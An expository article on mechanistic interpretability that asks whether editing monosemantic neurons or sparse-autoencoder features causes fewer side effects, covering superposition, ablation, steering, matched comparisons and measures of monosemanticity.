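# Monosemanticity and side effects: whether units that respond to a single feature cause less collateral damage when edited

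## What it means for a unit to carry one feature, and what counts as a side effect

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Much of the work consists of finding a part that responds to something recognisable, such as text in Arabic script, and changing that part to see how this affects the network's output. Many researchers expect that if a part responds to only one thing, removing or amplifying it should change that one thing and leave the rest of the network's behaviour alone. Developers would like to edit models this way, for example to remove dangerous knowledge without making the model worse at ordinary chemistry. Testing this expectation requires carefully defining "one thing", "edit" and "the rest".

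### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. For each piece of input, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, and a neuron is one entry in that list. In a language model, the pieces of input are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script".

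A neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Some neurons come close to being monosemantic, but many do not, which makes networks harder to read. In Inception v1, an image-recognition network, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The same terms apply to any other unit, meaning anything that a researcher edits as one piece.

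Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer has a fixed number of neurons (512 in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied), while text has far more properties worth tracking. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Only 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of 512 dimensions, so the additional ones have to overlap. This works because most features are absent most of the time, and two features with overlapping directions rarely occur together. When they do, or when a later layer reads one direction and picks up some of the other, the result is interference.

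Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script in their 512-neuron layer. It had weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest by that measure were negative. The neuron whose activity tracked the direction best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic script was only a small part, so someone inspecting the layer one neuron at a time would not have found the feature. They note that languages are natural candidates for sharing neurons because a passage is seldom in two languages at once.

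Polysemanticity is nonetheless different from superposition and can occur without it, as a toy case from the same paper shows. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training that minimises the loss will therefore produce the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions in the model overlap.

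### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a researcher who wants to edit one feature need not settle for a neuron. The usual tool for finding better candidates is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to rewrite a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder takes the activation vector **x** and computes a list of nonnegative numbers **f**:

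$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one latent, and the vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is that latent's decoder direction. When the latent is active, the decoder adds $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the rebuilt vector in proportion to $f_i$; when the latent is at zero, it adds nothing. An "SAE feature" is one such latent together with its direction. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

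$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a constant λ, and it drives most of them to zero on any given token. Because the decoder directions have length one, training cannot lower this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

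The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with up to 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 of these were active on an average token. Their SAEs took as input the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

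The SAE's training objective uses only the model's activations. It doesn't measure what a latent means or how editing the latent changes the model's output. An SAE feature can therefore be more or less monosemantic, like a neuron. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training data and 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic SAE feature was active. The share was 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent at activations above 5. Whether this unit carries one feature depends on which activations are counted, which is one reason monosemanticity scores disagree.

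### Ways of editing a unit

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. To zero-ablate a neuron, a researcher sets its entry in the activation vector to zero and lets the rest of the network run on the altered vector. Mean ablation sets the entry to its average over some body of text. The choice between them matters for neurons that are seldom silent. Suppose a neuron hovers around 3 and carries its information in small departures from that value. Setting it to zero then puts the later layers in a state that never occurred in training, and the damage is poor evidence of what the neuron carried. For an SAE feature the corresponding operation subtracts what the latent contributed:

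$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

A feature that is zero on nearly all text has an average close to zero, so ablating it by setting it to zero is almost the same as setting it to its average.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) writes it as $h' = h + \alpha d_f$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $d_f$ the decoder direction and $\alpha$ the strength. In clamping, a related method, the researcher fixes a latent at a chosen value $c$. This moves the activation vector by $(c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$, so clamping to zero is the same as zero ablation. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position and expressed the strength in multiples of the highest activation seen in the SAE's training data. They mostly worked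 between −10 and 10 times that maximum, and usually had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

Ablating a unit changes nothing on tokens where its activation is already zero, whereas steering changes the activations on every token where it is applied, including the great majority on which the feature would otherwise be inactive.

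SAE edits also have a risk that neuron edits don't, because the SAE's reconstruction is never exact. In the one-layer model, replacing the layer's activations with the output of the 4,096-latent SAE raised the loss 21 percent as much as deleting the whole layer would have. An experimenter who swapped in the reconstruction and then altered one latent would blame the latent for damage that came from the swap. Both Anthropic papers avoided this. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the single latent's contribution from the original vector, and Templeton and colleagues added the reconstruction error back unchanged.

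Weight editing changes the network's stored parameters, so the change persists without any intervention at run time. This can be simple for a neuron, since setting its outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating it on every input. An SAE feature has no weights of its own inside the network. One option is to remove its direction from every matrix that writes into the layer, replacing $W$ with $(I - \mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^\top)W$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is that direction scaled to length one. This is less selective than ablating the latent because it removes everything that lies along $\mathbf{d}$, including contributions from other features with overlapping directions.

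### Target effects and side effects

The target effect of an edit is the change it is meant to produce, and a side effect is any other change. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature on a short passage, the model got worse at predicting all the tokens in Arabic script. That is the target effect if the edit is meant to suppress Arabic script. The model also got better at predicting a full stop, which is a side effect even though it is an improvement.

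What counts as the target depends on the editor's purpose, which may not match the feature. The Arabic feature also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. An editor who used this unit to suppress Arabic but wanted to leave Urdu alone would do collateral damage however monosemantic the unit was, because its feature is broader than the target. The best-known demonstration of steering has the same ambiguity. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, reported asking it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". That name is an intended effect if the aim was a model obsessed with the bridge, but a side effect if the aim was a model that is more forthcoming about the bridge when the subject comes up. An experiment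 on side effects therefore has to fix the target in advance, or any result can be counted as either.

An edit can have few side effects because it is weak, and one that does nothing has none. Suppose edit X lowers the target behaviour by 10 points and shifts other behaviour by 2, while edit Y lowers the target by 2 points and shifts other behaviour by 1. Y has the smaller side effect, but it shifts other behaviour by 0.5 points for each point it lowers the target, compared with 0.2 for X.

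| Edit | Target effect | Side effect | Side effect per point of target effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

X is the cleaner edit because it causes 0.2 points of side effects per point of target effect, while Y causes 0.5. Y does less total damage, 1 point against 2, but it moves the target by only 2 points, compared with 10 for X. If Y's effects grew in proportion, strengthening it enough to match X's effect on the target would raise its side effects to 5 points.

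The ratio is only a first approximation, because side effects need not grow in proportion to the target effect. At extreme strengths, for example, collateral damage can take over the whole output and collapse it into repeated tokens. A matched comparison avoids assuming proportional growth. The experimenter adjusts the strength of each edit until both produce the same target effect, then compares their side effects. This is easy with steering, because α can take any value. With ablation, the experimenter can remove a fraction of a unit's activation, or remove more units, until the target effects match. Sometimes one edit cannot reach the other's target effect at any strength, so the two cannot be compared fairly at that level.

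Matching matters especially when comparing neurons with SAE features. Bricken and colleagues found that, in a random sample of text, an average of 88 percent of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54 percent of a neuron's. Ablating a feature therefore affects fewer tokens than ablating a neuron, so it will tend to disturb less regardless of what the two units represent. Without matching, researchers would wrongly attribute this difference to monosemanticity.

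### Where the expectation of clean edits came from

Early interest in sparse autoencoders came partly from the hope of targeted control. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would let researchers interpret when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, and that the features would together explain much of what the layer does. Researchers could then alter a network's behaviour "in predictable ways by changing the values of some features". They supported this with ablations and sampling experiments. In one experiment, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, whose continuation is obvious, and held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value while the model generated text. The resulting text fitted their interpretation of the feature.

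This was a favourable setting because the model had a single layer, so a feature's effect on the output was close to linear, with no later layers to distort or spread it. The features studied in detail were also cherry-picked to be easy to analyse, according to the paper.

Templeton and colleagues extended the claim to a production model. They reported that steering was "remarkably effective at modifying model outputs in specific, interpretable ways". When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for code errors to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault.

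"Specific" can mean that the intended change appears, or that only the intended change appears. The examples are good evidence for the first and very little evidence for the second, since the authors chose prompts on which the feature's meaning would show and did not set out to measure what else changed. They also compared SAE features with directions found by taking the difference between the model's activations on one or two examples with a concept and one or two without it. Steering along those directions failed to produce the expected behaviour in most of the seven cases tested. But all seven were picked because feature steering had already succeeded, and the test did not measure side effects. The authors write that they had not rigorously evaluated their features against other steering methods. They also list as a possible pitfall that a feature's downstream effects might diverge from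 what its activations suggest, though they had seen no evidence of this.

The public descriptions were less cautious. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced the bridge demonstration, called the edit "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with fine-tuning, which retrains a model on extra data. It also warned that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, similarly promised steering "in a precise, quantitative way" in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. Neither Anthropic paper had compared the side effects of editing features with those of editing neurons, or those of editing purer features with those of editing less pure ones.

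### Five claims that often run together

"Monosemantic units edit more cleanly" can stand for at least five different claims, and each needs its own experiment:

- Monosemantic neurons edit more cleanly than polysemantic neurons in the same network.
- SAE features edit more cleanly than neurons.
- Purer SAE features edit more cleanly than less pure features, within one dictionary.
- Purer dictionaries, meaning SAEs whose features are more monosemantic on average, allow cleaner edits than less pure dictionaries trained on the same network.
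- Networks trained to have more monosemantic units can be edited more cleanly than ordinary networks.

All five claims draw on the same intuition about overlapping directions. For example, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* starts from the expectation that steering disturbs more when a feature's decoder direction has many close neighbours. Yet any of the claims could be true while the others are false.

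SAE features might do better than neurons for reasons that have little to do with purity. A dictionary of 4,096 latents offers eight times as many candidates as a layer of 512 neurons, so its best match for a given target is likely to be closer. A decoder direction can also point anywhere, while a neuron is limited to its own axis. If these two differences fully explain the advantage, SAE features as a group will do better than neurons, but the purer features within the dictionary will do no better than the rest.

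A larger SAE dictionary could have purer features on average and still be worse for removing a concept, because of feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their dictionary of about 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. To remove San Francisco using the largest dictionary, an editor has to find and ablate all eleven, and no single feature's score predicts the combined side effects.

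The claim about training is the hardest to test, because the two networks being compared differ in more than monosemanticity. Training for monosemantic units can reduce performance somewhat, and a less capable network has fewer abilities for an edit to damage. A fair test would need two networks of similar ability and edits with equal effects on their targets.

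## Why editing a one-feature unit should do less damage, and where the argument can fail

The expectation of clean edits rests on a simple model of what an activation vector contains. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the vector as a sum of features. Each feature $j$ has a direction $\mathbf{v}_j$, scaled here to length one, and a strength $a_j$, which is zero when the feature is absent from the input:

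$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

This is an assumption about networks. Some of the evidence for it comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". If it holds, a later layer can estimate the strength of feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{v}_i$. The result is the feature's readout:

$$r_i = \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

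The first term is the feature's true strength. The rest is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with $\mathbf{v}_i$.

### Zeroing a neuron, ablating a latent and steering

Neuron $k$ holds the value $x_k = \sum_j a_j v_{jk}$, where $v_{jk}$ is the weight of feature $j$ on that neuron. Setting the neuron to zero removes a share of every active feature that has weight on it, and the readout of feature $i$ changes by $-v_{ik}x_k$. In its strictest form, the argument for monosemantic neurons is that if only one feature has weight on the neuron, this change is zero for all the others. Real neurons seldom meet this condition, because a neuron whose strongest responses all come from one feature can still have small weights from many others.

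Ablating a neuron can also leave most of the target feature intact. When feature $i$ is the only one active, zeroing neuron $k$ removes a fraction $v_{ik}^2$ of the feature's readout, so zeroing a neuron on which the feature has a weight of 0.1 removes only 1 percent. Removing a feature that is spread across many neurons requires zeroing many of them, and zeroing each one also removes part of other features.

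Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.707, 0.707). Neuron 1 is polysemantic because A and C both have weight on it. Zeroing neuron 1 erases A. On an input that contains only C, zeroing it also changes the activations from (0.707, 0.707) to (0, 0.707), which lowers the readout of C from 1 to 0.5.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions, and its latent for A fires only when A is present. Ablating that latent subtracts A's contribution, so it changes nothing on an input with only C. Steering by an amount $s$ along A, however, adds $s$ to neuron 1 on every input, which raises the readout of C by $0.707s$.

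| Only active feature (strength 1) | C's readout before any edit | Neuron 1 zeroed | Latent for A ablated | Steered by 1 along A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.71 |

The latent for A is therefore monosemantic, and it is clean to ablate but not to steer. In general, ablating A changes the readout of feature $i$ by $-a_A(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_A)$, and steering changes it by $s(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_A)$, so both changes are proportional to the overlap $\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_A$. Monosemanticity keeps $a_A$ at zero wherever A is absent, but it doesn't limit the overlap, which determines how far steering with a given $s$ moves the other readouts.

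Even the ablation has a small side effect when A and C occur together. With both at strength 1, the readout of C is 1.71, and removing A lowers it to 1. The new value measures C more accurately, but later layers would normally have received 1.71.

The latent and the neuron share a direction here, because A's direction is the axis of neuron 1, so the latent's advantage comes from the encoder. A latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ equals 1 for A alone and 0 for B or C alone, so ablating it subtracts only what belongs to A. An editor who instead removes A's direction from the network's weights loses this advantage.

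The encoder can also misidentify which features are present. A and B together, each at strength 1, produce (1, 1), the same vector as C alone at strength 1.41, so no SAE could distinguish the two cases. The penalty on latent activations is lower for one latent at 1.41 than for two that add up to 2, so the SAE will activate the latent for C. Ablating the latent for A then does nothing, although A is present. Such coincidences are rare if features are sparse enough. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a related problem for an idealised SAE: the more a dimension mixes several features, the weaker the SAE's estimates of them. In one example, two features with true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 were estimated as 0.2 and 0, while a feature with a dimension to itself kept its full value. Ablating the latent for the first feature would remove only a fifth of that feature's contribution.

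### Features that rarely meet

Networks overlap features because the overlap usually causes little error. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon.

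Each direction in the pentagon stands for exactly one feature, but it overlaps with the other four. The dot product is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between features further apart. Steering one feature by $s$ therefore raises two readouts by $0.31s$ and lowers the other two by $0.81s$. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) collects these dot products in an interference matrix. Each off-diagonal entry is how much one unit of steering along one feature moves the readout of another.

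The network tolerates interference in normal use because a ReLU with a suitable offset filters out weak readouts. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a later neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(r_C - 0.75)$. When only A is present, the readout of C is 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the neuron outputs zero. When only C is present, the readout is 1 and the neuron outputs 0.25.

This filter changes the effect of both edits:

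- Zeroing neuron 1 lowers the readout of C to 0.5, so the later neuron goes silent. Losing half of the readout means losing all of the output.
- Steering along A by 1 on an otherwise empty input raises the readout of C to 0.71, and the filter removes it. Steering by 2 raises it to 1.41, and the later neuron outputs 0.66, more than twice its response to C itself.

Doubling the steering strength has taken the side effect from nothing to something larger than the real signal.

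Steering can also combine features that were never active together in training, so the network had no reason to keep them from interfering. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal, preliminary note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy network on two groups of 100 features, with features from only one group active on any input. The connections between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. These connections matter if a researcher steers with a feature from one group while the other group is active.

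Pairs of opposite features make negative steering especially unpredictable, because pushing backwards along one feature is the same as turning the other on. Something like this may happen in real models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how the chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT represents the speaker of a text, whether its default assistant, a role-play persona or a story character. At the earliest of the three layers they examined, amplifying any of 27 SAE features made the model's prose more literary. Steering six of those features negatively made the text plainer and also brought back the assistant, which began commenting on the story or speaking through its characters. Two opposed features would produce this, but so would a single dimension that runs from storyteller to assistant.

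### What later layers read

A real network doesn't read each feature with one dot product, so the toy formula needs a more general version. Let $u_j(\mathbf{x})$ be any downstream quantity, such as the activation of a feature several layers later or the score that the model gives to a token. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* gives the first-order approximation for steering by $\alpha$ along the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_f$:

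$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla u_j(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{d}_f$$

The gradient $\nabla u_j(\mathbf{x})$ points in the direction in which a small change to the activation vector would raise $u_j$ fastest. The change in $u_j$ is the edit strength $\alpha$ times the gradient's projection onto the steered direction. Ablation replaces $\alpha$ with $-f(\mathbf{x})$, the negative of the latent's own activation.

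The side effects of steering therefore depend on the decoder direction and the later layers. The usual evidence for monosemanticity, a list of texts on which the unit fires, describes only $f(\mathbf{x})$. Two latents could fire on the same tokens and still have very different side effects if many later computations use the decoder direction of only one of them.

The gradient also varies with the input, and the formula fails when an edit is large enough to cross a threshold. On an input with only A, the filtered neuron from the example has a readout below the 0.75 threshold, so its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no effect at any steering strength. But steering by 1 raises the output to 0.66. *Pre-Intervention Prediction* uses the approximation only to motivate its choice of predictors, and the best predictor varied from model to model.

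The gradient will generally include connections that serve no purpose. When two layers both store their features in superposition, the weights between them unavoidably link some features that shouldn't be linked. Olah and colleagues call these unwanted links interference weights. They don't lower the model's loss and may raise it, but a signal added at one end will still pass through them. In one of their toy models, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, only the useful connections reappeared when they trained a second network from a different random start. A more elaborate version had interference weights as large as some useful ones, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds.

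Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANCET*, apply the same first-order reasoning to neurons. Suppose an editor changes neuron $k$ by $\Delta h_k$ to correct factual errors. The model's loss on a second task, staying faithful to the text in the prompt, then changes by about $g_k\,\Delta h_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the neuron. They argue that some neurons must affect both tasks. If every neuron affected at most one, the dot product of the two tasks' gradients would always be zero, and they assume that its average is not zero.

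The algebra is right, but the result is about what a neuron affects, whereas most researchers measure monosemanticity by what a neuron responds to. A neuron that fires only on dates could affect both factual accuracy and faithfulness. Wang and colleagues would call that neuron polysemantic, because they apply the term to any neuron with a gradient for both tasks. A non-zero $g_k$ also doesn't necessarily mean harm, since performance on the second task may improve.

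### What activates a unit and what the unit does

In practice, the gap between what a feature responds to and what it affects is large. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured responses and effects for SAE features in Gemma 2, sampling 100 features from each layer of the 2B and 9B models. For each feature, they projected its decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and took the 20 tokens it favoured most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that appear among these 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature by a large factor after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability and rank of the best-placed token on the list.

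Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Most features in the first half of the network had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and features in between tended to score low on both.

One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no recognisable effect at low and medium strengths. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

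The "primary" feature would do badly in any matched comparison, because the only strength at which it has an effect also destroys the text, even though it looks like the better candidate for a clean edit when judged by what activates it. Discarding features with low output scores raised the average number of on-topic tokens in a steered passage from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4 at the strictest threshold, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. Arad and colleagues tested only amplification. A feature that steers badly could still be clean to ablate if later layers use it to recognise context and it doesn't make any particular word more likely.

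### One concept in several units

The derivation assumed that one latent carries all of feature A. If four latents each carry a quarter of it, ablating one removes only a quarter of the signal, and a later layer with a low threshold may not respond to the loss. The edit then has few side effects only because it is weak. Removing the whole feature requires ablating all four latents, and their side effects accumulate. If each ablation shifts the rest of the network by a distance of 1, all four together shift it by 4 if the shifts are in the same direction, and by about 2 if the directions are unrelated.

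The number of latents that share a feature depends partly on chance. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating a feature in one SAE has the same effect as ablating the matching feature in a second SAE, trained on the same network from a different random start. It also builds replacements from up to eight features, because one feature in the first SAE may be split over several in the second.

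Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, compared editing one feature with editing a group of features. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, all facts it could already recall. To find groups, they linked SAE features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together across the tokens of a prompt (a correlation above 0.9), dropped those that fire on more than 1 percent of tokens in general text, and used the connected clusters that remained. They then ablated one country's cluster and amplified another's. After ablating China's cluster and amplifying Nigeria's, for example, they counted the edit as a success if the model answered "Abuja" when asked for the capital of China. For the single-feature version, they used, for each country or type of fact, the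 feature whose ablation shifted the model's predictions most.

| Change to the question | Single features | Groups of features |
|---|---|---|
| Different country | 83% | 96% |
| Different type of fact | 83% | 93% |
| Both | 75% | 90% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that groups of features represent these concepts together. The gaps of 10 to 15 points support that, although a single feature was enough in at least three quarters of cases. Every edit also amplified a replacement, so the single-feature figures don't measure how well ablation works by itself.

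They also measured accuracy on questions that the edit should not have affected. The unedited model answered every question in all three tasks correctly. Ablating the country and fact groups left accuracy at 100 percent on other country questions and on a task about changing the form of verbs, but reduced it to 93 percent on word translation. Ablating the groups for the verb task did much more damage to other questions, reducing accuracy to 73 percent on country facts, 64 percent on translation and 63 percent on other verb questions. They did not repeat this test with single features, so the study cannot show how much of the damage came from editing groups. Some of it may also have come from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction at each edited layer.

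In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues ablated single features without a replacement. They give no figures, but report that this rarely changed the behaviour they already knew the feature was tied to. They suggest that other latents may carry the same information, and that the model may derive it again at another token, where the edited latent plays no part. This fits with the high success rate of single features in the country experiment, because adding a strong signal can work even when removing one of several carriers does not.

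For this reason they relied on steering, at plus and minus twice each feature's peak activation, and had a language model judge whether the effect was consistent. They then applied the same test to 50 random directions per layer. A direction passed if the judge found the same effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs for at least two combinations of prompt type and steering direction (plus or minus). At the three layers, 72, 60 and 40 percent of the random directions passed, so a consistent effect under strong steering is weak evidence that a unit controls anything in particular. However, the random directions had less coherent effects. Of those that passed, 69 to 85 percent were classed as having indistinct effects, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the selected SAE features, and none brought out the assistant's traits.

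### Compensation by later layers

Ablations can also appear weak because later layers compensate for them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads, which make up an attention layer, and to text from across the training distribution. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

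Self-repair complicates any test of monosemanticity. If later layers restore most of what an ablation removed, both the target effect and the side effects will be small, whatever the unit represented. If they restore the target but leave other features damaged, the side effects will look larger relative to the target effect than they would have without the repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the network repairs nothing when a component is ablated. In their account, some later components always counteract an earlier one, and ablating the earlier one also removes their response to it. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.4, for a net contribution of 0.6. Ablating the first component removes both effects, so the score falls by 0.6. A researcher who expected a drop of 1.0 would conclude that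 the network had repaired 0.4 of it.

Ahmad and colleagues express this as a straight line, $E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$, where the response of a downstream unit $r$ is a constant plus a fixed gain $\gamma_r$ times the signed strength $\lambda$ of the intervention. On a task about judging factual claims, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they identified in four models fitted this law. Where it holds, compensation does not invalidate the first-order formula, because the gradient already includes it. The other 13 directions need a different explanation, and the law has not yet been tested on a wide range of tasks.

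### Activations the model does not normally produce

A latent that overlaps only slightly with every other feature can still do damage if an editor pushes it too far. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's activations lie close to a curved surface, called a manifold, inside the much larger space of possible vectors. Steering moves the activation vector in a straight line, so stronger steering takes it further from the surface, into regions where the later layers had no training and their output becomes less reliable.

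*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering along a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the model's activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curve produced outputs closer to those the model gives without intervention.

Output can deteriorate steeply as steering strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent answers to all 313 test prompts at strength 1, to 63 at strength 3, and to only 4 at strength 5. The steering vectors were differences between average activations, not SAE features, but adding an SAE feature's decoder direction is the same operation. Units with weak effects on the target are therefore at a disadvantage in a matched comparison, because the editor has to push them further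 from normal activations to get the same result.

Ablation can also take a model off the surface. Ablating the Monday feature on a prompt about Monday may leave an activation that represents a day of the week but no particular day, which ordinary text would seldom produce. In a similar case, Deng and colleagues ablated the group for China, and the model no longer gave "Beijing" as the capital. Its most likely answer was "Madrid", at 39 percent, followed by Warsaw and Rome.

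### Changes that follow from the target change

Some changes follow logically from the target change. Replacing China with Nigeria, for example, also changes the capital, the currency and the language. An editor who wants the model to treat the country in the prompt as Nigeria needs all three to change, but if the editor wants only a different capital, the changes to the currency and language are collateral damage.

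Measures that count every downstream change can't make this distinction. The collateral score in *Pre-Intervention Prediction* is the number of later SAE features that move by more than a fixed threshold, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the output. A later feature for Nigerian cities would add as much to this count as an unrelated feature for punctuation. A monosemantic unit for a broad concept could score worse on such a measure than a polysemantic unit that affects very little, because the model correctly draws many conclusions from the broad concept. An experimenter can avoid this by listing the expected consequences before the edit and counting only changes that aren't on the list. That is feasible for capitals and currencies but much harder for a feature such as honesty or sadness, because nobody has written down its proper consequences.

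## How monosemanticity is measured, and why the scores disagree

To test whether editing monosemantic units causes fewer side effects, researchers need to measure how monosemantic each unit is, but they have not agreed on how. Some measures need a list of labelled concepts, some compare the inputs that activate a unit, and some rely on a language model's description of those inputs. The same unit can score high on one measure and low on another, so a study's conclusion about side effects may depend on which measure it used.

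### Scores that need labelled concepts

The class selectivity index suits image recognition, where every image has a class label. It compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

If activations are never negative, the index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. But it can be close to 1 even for a unit with two meanings. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally common classes and a unit fires at strength 1 on cats and cars and nothing else. Then $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is 1/999 and the index is 0.998. A unit that responds only to fur, and fires equally on 200 classes of furry animal, has an index of only 0.67.

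*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses *semantic consistency* for image models, which is the share of a unit's top-activating images that belong to their most common class. The cat-and-car unit would score about 0.5, which is more sensible, but the fur unit would score close to zero.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, narrow the comparison to two senses of one word, such as "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside. Their Sense Selectivity Index divides the difference between a unit's average activations on the two senses by the pooled standard deviation:

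$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A-\mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

They call a unit sense-selective if its index is above 2, and sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. Computing the index requires text labeled with the sense of each word. The index covers only the two senses being compared, so a neuron that fired on riverbanks, poetry and HTTP requests would still count as perfectly selective for "bank".

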